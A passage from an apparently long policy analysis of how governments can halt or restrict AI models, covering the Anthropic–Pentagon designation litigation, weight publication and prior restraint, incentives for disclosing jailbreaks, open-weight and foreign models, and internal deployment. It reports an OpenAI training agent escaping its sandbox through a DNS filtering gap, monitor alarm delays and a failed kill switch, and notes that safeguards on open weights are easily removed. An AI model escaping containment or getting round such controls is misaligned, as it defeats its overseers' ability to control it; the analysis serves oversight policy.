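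Congress could settle the dispute by explicitly granting the power and setting the conditions for its use. Rozenshtein called for a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. He pointed out that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had himself proposed letting the government block models with unacceptable risks, days before the June order. The doctrine restrains federal agencies, so it would not stop a state from enforcing a shutdown law that its legislature had passed.

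### How the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

The First Amendment bars officials from using even a valid power to punish a company for criticising them. Anthropic has accused the Pentagon of punishing it for such criticism.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

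On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company "radical left". About an hour later Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and said no military contractor could do any business with it. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts and from the work its contractors do on them.

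Hegseth used two procurement statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage sensitive defence systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 covers a risk from "any person" and applies to more kinds of technology. Challenges under the second statute go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on 9 March.

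### Two courts, two answers

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and government lawyers eventually stopped arguing otherwise. They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

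Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth and Trump had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology, and the memo listed the company's statements to the press as a reason to distrust it. The Pentagon also did not act as if it feared sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

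Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first, because no one had shown that the matter was urgent. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. That court held that officials must first disclose their unclassified evidence and let the company answer it, unless there is a specific need for urgency. Lin also concluded that an American supplier that openly insisted on contract terms was not an "adversary" under section 3252. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

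The D.C. Circuit, considering section 4713, sided with the government instead. In April it refused to suspend the designation, contrasting one company's financial losses with the military's need to choose its AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users, and that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably doubt whether Claude would work as needed.

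The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the speech had not caused the exclusion. Its main argument, reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), was that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon expanded its business with the company, and that the Pentagon acted only when contract talks failed. The majority also held that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards satisfied due process. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the action, so she did not reach the free speech question.

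The two readings of the statutes are compatible, because "any person" is much broader than "adversary". The rulings on retaliation are harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit's explanation is plausible for the exclusion itself, since a customer can refuse a supplier that rejects its terms, but it does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work. Lin, who was judging this wider set of measures, explains that better.

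The government narrowed the designation during the California case. Its lawyers said contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing software for defence systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words suggested a narrower purpose. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit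 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the Clearinghouse still listed Anthropic's case as open in November.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under section 4713, while Lin's judgment rejects the wider ban. Neither ruling directly covers an order to stop selling a model to the public. But Lin stressed that the government has more freedom when it chooses its own suppliers than when it uses its power over everyone else, so an order to halt sales made in anger would be easier to challenge than a cancelled contract. Officials could protect a genuine safety order by having technical staff write the assessment before anyone announces a decision, and by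 keeping the people who negotiate with the company out of the process.

### Stopping a developer from publishing weights

An order not to publish weights looks more like a classic prior restraint, because it stops someone from releasing a file to the public. The closest case is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, and export rules required him to get a licence first. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. It reasoned that his source code was speech because programmers use code to explain ideas to one another. The full court withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the export rules before the court decided it, so *Bernstein* is not binding.

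Later decisions accepted that code can be speech but gave the government more freedom to restrict it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The court reasoned that the order targeted what the program did when run, so the government had to meet a less demanding test.

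Weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's source code, which programmers can read and learn from. Nobody can understand an argument by reading billions of numbers. Largely for this reason, Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. A developer could reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that publishing them helps other people create speech. Judges who follow *Corley* will probably treat a restriction on dangerous weights as a rule about a tool, but a judge persuaded by *Bernstein* could decide otherwise.

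The government would have a good argument for acting before publication, since it cannot recall the copies afterwards. Its case would be weaker if similar weights were already public. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. If a free Chinese model could already write the same attack code, a judge would want to know what banning the release of an American model's weights would achieve.

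A law restricting weights would be easiest to uphold if it covered only models that had shown a specific dangerous ability in tests, left researchers free to publish papers about them, and required a quick decision that the developer could challenge in court. A licensing requirement for all weights, with no deadline or published criteria, would have many of the features the Ninth Circuit panel objected to in Bernstein's case.

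## Whether enforcement power discourages candid disclosure

Courts might uphold a well-designed order to halt a model, but officials can issue one only if they know the model is dangerous. They may have to learn that from the developer, which knows more about the model than anyone else. The argument that strong powers backfire is that a company that reports a danger risks a fine or a halt order, so the heavier the possible sanctions, the less companies will report.

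### How much only the developer knows

A developer can see how a model behaved in training, what staff use it for internally and what customers have asked it to do. Outsiders can see very little of this, but anyone with an account can look for a jailbreak in a hosted model. Amazon, though an investor in Anthropic, found the jailbreak that led to the June export-control order and told the White House.

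Anthropic has since made such discoveries more likely. When it relaunched Fable 5, it announced a programme for researchers to submit suspected cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a site that collects reports of security flaws. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

A developer therefore cannot count on keeping a jailbreak secret for long. It has a much better chance of hiding what happens inside the company. If a model deceived its developer during an internal test, perhaps only a dozen employees would know. The worry that enforcement power discourages disclosure is strongest in cases like that.

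### What a company risks by reporting

EU law gives companies some reason to fear reporting. Officials can use what a provider tells them to build a case against it. The AI Act's rules on the Commission's fines for providers of general-purpose models also do not mention self-reporting, although national authorities must consider it when they set other fines under the Act.

The June order is weaker evidence that governments punish candour, because it followed Amazon's report rather than a disclosure by Anthropic. Some commentators blamed the order on Anthropic's openness about AI's dangers in general. Just Security quoted Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, who attributed it to "fear mongering" by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing of frontier models. A rival company may give fewer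 such warnings if it believes they lead to controls. But LeCun offered no evidence that the warnings caused the order, and a general warning is very different from a report about a particular flaw.

### When it pays to report

Heavier sanctions do not necessarily reduce disclosure, because people who keep quiet also risk being sanctioned. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, use a simple model of the choice facing someone who has broken a rule. The rule-breaker can report the violation and pay an amount *r*, or keep quiet and face a probability *p* of being caught and paying a larger amount *s*. The rule-breaker reports if *r* is no greater than *p* × *s*.

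The model also applies to costs of reporting other than fines. Suppose the hypothetical company expects reporting its jailbreak to cost $50 million in repairs and lost sales. If the penalty for concealment is $1 million, the most that California's law allows, the company saves money by keeping quiet even if it is certain to get caught. If the penalty is $900 million, which is 3% of a turnover of $30 billion, reporting is cheaper once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 5.6%.

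| Cost of reporting | Penalty for concealment | Chance of getting caught that makes reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | None is high enough |
| $50 million | $900 million | 5.6% |
| $300 million | $900 million | 33% |
| $900 million | $900 million | 100% |

A company would lose the $300 million in the third row if officials took a model earning $10 million a day offline for 30 days. In the last row, a company that confesses pays as much as one that officials catch, so it has no reason to confess unless it is certain to be caught.

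The figures leave out the cost of the repair, which a company that gets caught may have to pay on top of the penalty. That would raise the cost of concealment, if caught, to $51 million in the first row and $950 million in the second. Reporting would then be worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reached 98% or 5.3%, respectively, so the two penalties would still create very different incentives to report.

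Companies have more reason to report problems with a model if a regulator can fine them for concealment, but less reason if it can halt the model in response. A regulator with both powers could therefore receive more reports than a safety institute or fewer, depending on the size of the fine, the losses from a halt, and how likely the regulator is to discover the problems itself.

The chance of getting caught depends partly on the regulator's technical skill. If the regulator examines one model in ten and its testers miss half the flaws, the chance is 5%, slightly too low to make the company report. Better testers could raise it enough to make the company report, even if the law stayed the same.

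A company can also report a mild version of the truth, for example by admitting that the jailbreak exists but playing down what it can do. Suppose a full report costs the company $50 million and a mild one costs $5 million. In Kaplow and Shavell's extended model, the regulator can remove the advantage of understating by checking about 5% of mild reports, if the total penalty for lying is $900 million and the checks reveal the truth.

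Leniency towards companies that report violations does not have to make them careless. Suppose the fine is $900 million and the chance of getting caught is 10%. A company that conceals a violation would then lose $90 million on average. If the regulator charged a company that confesses the same $90 million, the violation would be no more attractive than before, and the regulator would save the cost of investigating.

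With a 1% chance of getting caught, however, the company would report only if doing so cost $9 million or less. The repair alone might cost more than that, so even a complete waiver of the fine might not persuade the company to report. A company is likely to be in this position when only a few employees know the secret.

Companies do not always behave as the economic model predicts. Kaplow and Shavell note that some violators underestimate the penalty or do not realise they have broken a rule. An engineer at an AI company who finds a jailbreak may also worry more about annoying a manager than about the company being fined.

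### Companies that reported their own pollution

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to reduce or waive penalties for companies that promptly disclosed a violation, corrected it and took steps to prevent another. It also gave them a loose assurance that it would not refer them for criminal prosecution. More than 10,000 organisations have since reported violations at nearly 28,000 facilities, according to the National Law Review.

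Fear of getting caught seems to have encouraged many companies to disclose their own breaches. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) summarises the pair's earlier finding that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or marked them out for extra scrutiny. It also cites research by Stretesky and Gabriel on breaches of the Clean Air Act. Companies that disclosed their breaches were more likely than those caught by regulators to be in industries and regions with many inspections.

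Another comparison, however, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to disclose. It covered all 551 companies that used the EPA's policy in the 1999 and 2000 fiscal years and 551 randomly chosen companies that the agency had caught. Both comparisons leave out companies that neither disclosed their violations nor were caught, and those companies matter most for this question.

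Research on company accounts gives more support to the worry about enforcement. Pfarrer and colleagues studied more than 2,500 listed companies over eight years, 170 of which voluntarily corrected their published earnings. Companies were more likely to do this under informal pressure from others in their industry and less likely to do it in response to formal sanctions. These results may differ from the EPA results because companies must correct their accounts publicly and risk being sued by shareholders, whereas the EPA reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations.

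About 55% of the violations that companies disclosed to the EPA fall under a law that requires them to report the hazardous chemicals they store and release. Many of these were probably paperwork failures. Toffel and Short cite an argument that companies do not disclose significant violations because they would lose more than they gain under the EPA's disclosure policy.

The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have presented "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. A similar exclusion in an AI law would probably cover a jailbreak that could shut down hospital computers. A government that copied the policy might therefore receive many disclosures about forms filed late but few about dangerous models.

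### Pilots and air traffic controllers

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had had the same misunderstanding and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but United had no established way to warn other airlines (NASA, 2021).

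The US government responded in April 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send reports to the space agency, NASA, which removes the names and looks for hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system and waives penalties for most unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The waiver, described in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, does not cover accidents or crimes.

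NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received more than 106,000 reports in 2023, and its newsletter, *CALLBACK*, says it has recently received more than 10,000 a month. NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity. People trust the system enough to use it, but the counts don't measure how many would have reported without immunity. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating them as valid statistics.

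Denmark offers a clearer comparison over time. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal what was in incident reports. Airlines complained, and accident investigators stopped sending the authority additional information. In 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996, according to the Danish Civil Aviation Administration (2007).

In 2001, Denmark's parliament voted unanimously to make air traffic controllers and pilots report incidents. The authorities cannot prosecute them on the basis of their reports, and anyone who breaches the reports' confidentiality commits an offence, according to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. A Danish paper for ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, described a clear improvement in reporting after two years.

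Reporting fell in Denmark after the authority had to publish the reports. No new fine was introduced, so the fall is better evidence about the effect of confidentiality than about the effect of penalties. The recovery is harder to interpret because the 2001 law introduced compulsory reporting, confidentiality and immunity together. Legal protection doesn't make everyone candid. In an online survey of 539 pilots based in Europe, where EU law protects people who report honest mistakes, 33% said they had failed to report safety information to their airline or had under-reported it. In an earlier Australian survey, the figure was 53%.

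The aviation schemes mainly protect individuals, such as a pilot who can report a mistake with immunity and fly again the next day. Immunity from fines may not be enough to make an AI company candid, because the company might still have to take its best-selling model offline after reporting a problem.

### How a law could encourage candour

The least drastic change would be limited immunity. A regulator could agree not to fine a company for a flaw that it reports within three days and works to repair, unless the company had broken the rules deliberately. The regulator could still order a repair or halt the model.

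Guerrero and Innes compared industries across US states from 1989 to 2003, when state laws differed in how far they protected companies that audited their own pollution. Limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it, apparently because companies had less reason to prevent it. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to police themselves went on to have fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, but only if they already had clean records. An AI regulator could likewise offer more generous terms to developers that had been honest before.

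A company with immunity from a fine might still lose $300 million from a month offline. If a partial restriction was safe, the regulator could reduce that loss by letting the company keep serving most customers while testing a filter. The binding commitments available under EU law could work this way. If only a full shutdown was safe, the company would still have a strong reason not to disclose the problem.

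Confidentiality would stop competitors and attackers from learning about the flaw through the government. The EU's rules already protect trade secrets this way. A regulator would also need a way to warn hospitals without naming the model or describing the technique.

Protecting whistleblowers raises the chance that officials will find out. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report certain catastrophic dangers, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Even a small chance that employees will speak up could change a company's decision. If six employees know about the jailbreak and each has an independent 1% chance of telling officials, the chance that at least one does is about 5.9%, which is just enough to make it worthwhile for the company to report in the $900 million example.

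Governments can also punish concealment separately from the underlying violation. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of American law on hazardous substances, under which companies can be fined and individuals imprisoned for failing to report a release, in addition to any penalty for the release itself. Hit-and-run laws follow the same principle.

A penalty for concealment only works if there is a duty to disclose. In the EU and the three American states with frontier AI laws, a company probably does not have to report a jailbreak that nobody has exploited, so it might face no penalty for staying silent until an official asks about it. A narrow duty to report serious unexploited jailbreaks would encourage more candour than a higher maximum fine for breaking a duty that does not cover them.

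The last remedy is to separate the people who investigate from the people who punish. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents and can subpoena evidence, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It publishes the probable cause and makes recommendations, and lawyers cannot use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The regulator, the FAA, can still gather its own evidence and take action. The reporting system for pilots has a similar division. NASA says it acts as an independent third party between the FAA and the industry because the public trusts NASA.

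A government could give an AI investigator the same combination of powers. The UK institute has much of the necessary expertise but cannot compel a developer to answer. H.R. 9363 would protect what companies tell the US center but would not let the center demand anything.

A complete ban on sharing information between the two bodies would be dangerous if the investigator learned that criminals were about to use a jailbreak and could not tell anyone able to stop them. The law could let the investigator pass on evidence of serious danger to support an order to repair or halt the model, but bar its use to fine a company that had reported promptly. Developers would be somewhat less candid than under a complete ban, but officials could act on what they heard.

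### What AI developers have done since June 2026

The June order gave developers a new reason to consider what they told the US government. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, objected that officials had published no threshold for switching a model off and had given the company no way to contest the decision. His objection suggests why companies might share less, though he did not predict that they would. A company that cannot tell which findings will lead to a shutdown cannot estimate the risk of reporting one, and a cautious lawyer may assume that any of them will.

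Anthropic responded by publicly promising to share more with officials: it would notify them about significant jailbreaks, let them test the new safeguards it built in response, and give them its reports on malicious users before publication. It announced this on the day the government lifted the restrictions, after more than two weeks of negotiation. The promise is evidence that pressure can produce commitments to disclose, but weaker evidence about what the company would volunteer. Anthropic also decides which jailbreaks are significant, and it regarded all those reported in Fable 5 by then as minor.

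The prospect of enforcement did not stop Anthropic and OpenAI from disclosing incidents to the EU, but neither was fully forthcoming. Both told the Commission about their models' break-ins before the public knew. However, OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems, and neither company volunteered enough to avoid a formal request in October.

The UK institute cannot punish anyone, yet Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their September models from it when the White House asked them to. A body without enforcement powers can also lose access to models, especially if a more powerful body wants the company to withhold them.

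This evidence cannot establish whether enforcement power has made developers more or less candid overall. Outsiders cannot count the jailbreaks that companies hide. A rise in disclosures might mean that companies have become more honest or that more has gone wrong. The EU's powers also arrived in the same months as stronger models and several security incidents, so comparing disclosures before and after August 2026 would mix their effects. Most of the public evidence concerns two companies, and the Commission has not yet fined either.

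Random checks would provide better evidence. The Commission could ask each large developer for a small sample of its internal test records, chosen by date, and compare the dangers recorded there with what the company had already reported. If it did this before and after its first large fine, it could see whether companies had started to leave more out of their reports.

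## Open-weight, foreign and internally used models

A valid halt order may not stop a model from running, even if the developer has told officials everything it knows. Such an order works best when a company within the government's reach controls every computer that runs the model. If the developer has published the weights, other people have copies. If it is based abroad, it may own nothing in the country that a court could seize. And if it uses the model only internally, a law on products for sale may not apply.

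### After a developer publishes the weights

If the company in the imagined case had published its model's weights a month ago, the jailbreak would hardly matter, because users could remove the safeguards themselves. The developer's filters run on its own computers, so a downloaded copy does not have them. Anyone with the weights can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of the institute's cyber tasks, the testers just repeated the requests.

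Volunteers compress published weights to fit cheaper machines, companies retrain them for particular jobs, and hosting firms offer them through their own APIs. A developer can do little about copies once they spread. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody put them on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but people kept sharing the file.

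| Who receives the order | What it can stop | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher | Its own downloads, its hosted version and later releases | Every copy already made |
| A download site | Downloads of the copies it can recognise | File-sharing networks and foreign sites |
| A cloud company that offers the model | Use through that service | Customers who load the weights onto rented machines themselves |
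| Someone running a copy | That copy | All other copies |

Download sites would struggle to recognise modified copies. A site can identify an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a number calculated from the file's contents, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

The EU AI Act has a related gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the Commission probably could not fine someone who did it.

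The best time to act on an open-weight model is before its weights are published. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The UK institute and the US center tested it together in the interval. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it was significantly weaker than the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. Even if they had found it stronger, neither body could have made Moonshot delay publishing the weights.

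### Why export rules do not cover published weights

The US export rules that took Fable 5 offline generally exclude software that is already widely available. Section 734.7 treats unclassified software as published once the public can get it and freely pass it on, for example from an open website. Harvard Law Review links this exception to the First Amendment's protection of access to information, and suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on it for Fable 5. An open-weight developer would have a much stronger claim, because the public actually has its model. The Biden administration's abandoned control on model weights also did not apply to published weights.

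The Commerce Department could send an "is informed" letter before a developer published a model's weights. It is unclear whether publishing the weights would then violate the letter or put them beyond the department's authority. The developer could also argue that the letter was a prior restraint on speech.

The White House's voluntary review has a similar gap. So far it does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

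### How far open models lag behind

Halting a hosted model achieves less once people can download another model that does the same things. Edwards and Emberson (2026) report in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, had measured a gap of about three months in October 2025.

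The gap in cyber abilities seems to be somewhat larger. AISI estimates it at four to seven months for two Chinese models, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3.

These estimates depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen.

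Open models are also further behind on long attacks. AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the leading US models averaged 28.5, TechInformed reported. The UK and US testers still concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once directed and given initial access. A rural clinic may fit that description better than a large city hospital.

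Open models also help defenders. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. An order removing such a model from legitimate hosts would hurt defenders without removing the copies criminals already have.

### Reaching a developer with no local assets

The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, but fines against them can be hard to collect. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's regulatory penalties, so the regulator has to target something the company owns or values in the EU.

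European regulators have had this problem with Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no EU office. France fined it €20 million in 2022 and another €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply with the first decision. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and considered whether it could hold the directors personally responsible. Clearview maintained that European data protection law did not apply to it.

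A local representative solves this problem only if it has assets or real responsibility. Blockport, a news site, reports that OpenAI's subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for the company's EU compliance. A law firm that only receives letters for a Chinese developer would give officials much less leverage. The AI Act also exempts providers of open-source models from having to appoint a representative, unless the models carry systemic risk.

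Brazil showed in 2024 how a government can combine several kinds of pressure. The social network X had closed its Brazilian office and refused court orders to remove certain accounts. On 30 August a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, ordered internet providers to block X until it complied and named a legal representative. He also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day, about $9,000, for people who bypassed the block. He froze the local bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company also controlled by X's owner, Elon Musk. In September X changed how it routed its traffic, which briefly made it available again to many users. It then removed the accounts, appointed a representative and paid its fines, and the judge let it return on 8 October.

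X complied after 39 days, probably because it had millions of Brazilian users to lose and a sister company with money in the country. A developer with few local customers would have less reason to comply.

Officials can also turn to companies that distribute the model. If Apple and Google remove an app from their stores, people can no longer install it, but existing copies and the website may still work. Cloud companies are a better target when they run the model themselves. Microsoft and Amazon added DeepSeek's R1 model to their cloud services within days of its release in January 2025. Either would probably obey an American or European order to remove it, but DeepSeek could continue to serve customers from China.

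### How well network blocks work

Internet providers can block a foreign chatbot by refusing to look up its address or by dropping traffic to it. A user can often get round this with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends the traffic through another country.

Italy's brief loss of ChatGPT in 2023 provides some evidence, although OpenAI cut off Italian users itself. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round blocks rose significantly over the same period.

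Research on film piracy in Britain suggests that blocking many sites works better than blocking one. Brett Danaher and colleagues found that blocking The Pirate Bay in 2012 mainly sent its users to other pirate sites and to VPNs, but that blocking 53 sites in 2014 reduced piracy. A government that blocked one chatbot might likewise send its users to another, especially if several hosts offered the same open-weight model.

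Blocks are therefore most useful when the harm comes from many casual users, as with the sexualised images that people made with Grok. They are poorly suited to the imagined cyber jailbreak, because a determined criminal will find a VPN and may not be in the country anyway. If someone in Russia used a model hosted in China to attack a British hospital, a British network block would make no difference.

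### When another country switches a model off

A government can also lose access to a model it wants to keep using. When the US restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, British and French ministers had no part in the decision and no right to appeal. CEPA, a Washington think tank, concluded that building their operations on American frontier AI leaves US allies vulnerable. It also noted that American export controls do not apply to Chinese models.

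An open-weight model is an obvious backup for anyone who might lose access to a closed one. AISI says one benefit of such models is that the provider cannot change or withdraw them once they are in use. A health service that relied on Mythos 5 to find software flaws could keep an open model on its own computers and accept abilities several months out of date. Governments that fear being cut off therefore have a reason to encourage open-weight models, even though these are the hardest to stop.

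### Models that never leave the company

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites an estimate by the testing organisation METR that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Companies increasingly use such models to help build the next generation, which gives the models access to valuable code and large amounts of computing power. A dangerous model could therefore do harm before the company releases it.

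Product laws often apply too late to prevent this. China's rules on chatbots exclude models that a company uses only internally. The three US state laws require summaries of internal risks, and the SAFE AI bill would require tests before internal use. But no US law discussed here clearly lets officials stop a company from using a model internally because it is dangerous.

The EU AI Act is ambiguous about models that are only used internally. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or an AI system goes into service. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, the duties for models should also not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

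Pistillo nevertheless argues that the Act can cover much internal use. Its definition of "putting into service" includes a company supplying an AI system for its own use in the EU. Recital 97 also treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system that is put into service. So if OpenAI gave staff in Dublin an internal coding agent, the Act might already apply to the agent and the model inside it. The argument is weaker if the agent runs and works only in California, although the Act covers some systems whose output people use in the EU.

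A separate exception, Article 2(6), covers models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, drawing on EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small, controlled scientific experiments from research aimed at a product. On this reading, a model built to study how AI systems deceive people could be exempt, but one that helped train the next commercial model could not. He accepts that the boundary is blurred, because a scientific discovery may later improve a product.

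Pistillo's reading is reasonable, but a developer could rely on Recital 97's words about internal processes, and no court has settled the question. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with EU and Californian law, covers released models but includes internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight. Even if Pistillo is right, the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model concerns its availability on the market. The Commission could probably request safety measures for internal use, but it would struggle to order a company to stop using a model internally.

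### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI has stopped its own internal work without such an order. On 20 September 2026, it was training an AI agent to search a stored copy of the web, without live internet access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's safety case had assumed this could not happen.

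OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI ended the training run and decided not to restart it. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any work in which those models used tools. According to IANS, the company said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further.

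ChatGPT and the public API stayed online during the pause, so it is good evidence that a developer will interrupt valuable research after a safety failure, but weaker evidence that it would withdraw a product and lose sales. A government would have struggled to order the same pause, because officials would have had to learn about an incident inside the company and then find a law that covered a training run.

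TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central stop system for the company's research computers. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also stops output if the system itself breaks down. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to detect a problem. If detection took as long as it did in September, an agent could have about 18 minutes before a reviewer saw the alarm.

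A system like this could help a regulator with power over internal use, because the company could carry out a halt order almost immediately. The regulator would still depend on the company's staff to operate it, and would need access to its records to check that work had not quietly resumed.

### Controlling computing power

If officials have no power over a model's owner, they may still be able to act against the computers the owner uses. This works best during training, because a frontier developer needs thousands of specialised chips for weeks, usually in large data centres that are hard to hide. A government could order the data centre or cloud company to stop the work, an approach that California's vetoed SB 1047 partly anticipated. The government could give the same order if a developer was running thousands of copies of a dangerous model internally.

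In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asked governments to require companies that host models to secure the systems they control. Officials could go further and require the same companies to stop serving a particular model.

Running one copy of a model takes far less computing power than training it. Kimi K3 is one of the largest open models, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). If each parameter takes up half a byte, the weights occupy 1.4 terabytes and would just fit in the memory of one server with eight 192-gigabyte AI chips. Few individuals own such a server, but many companies do, and anyone can rent one.

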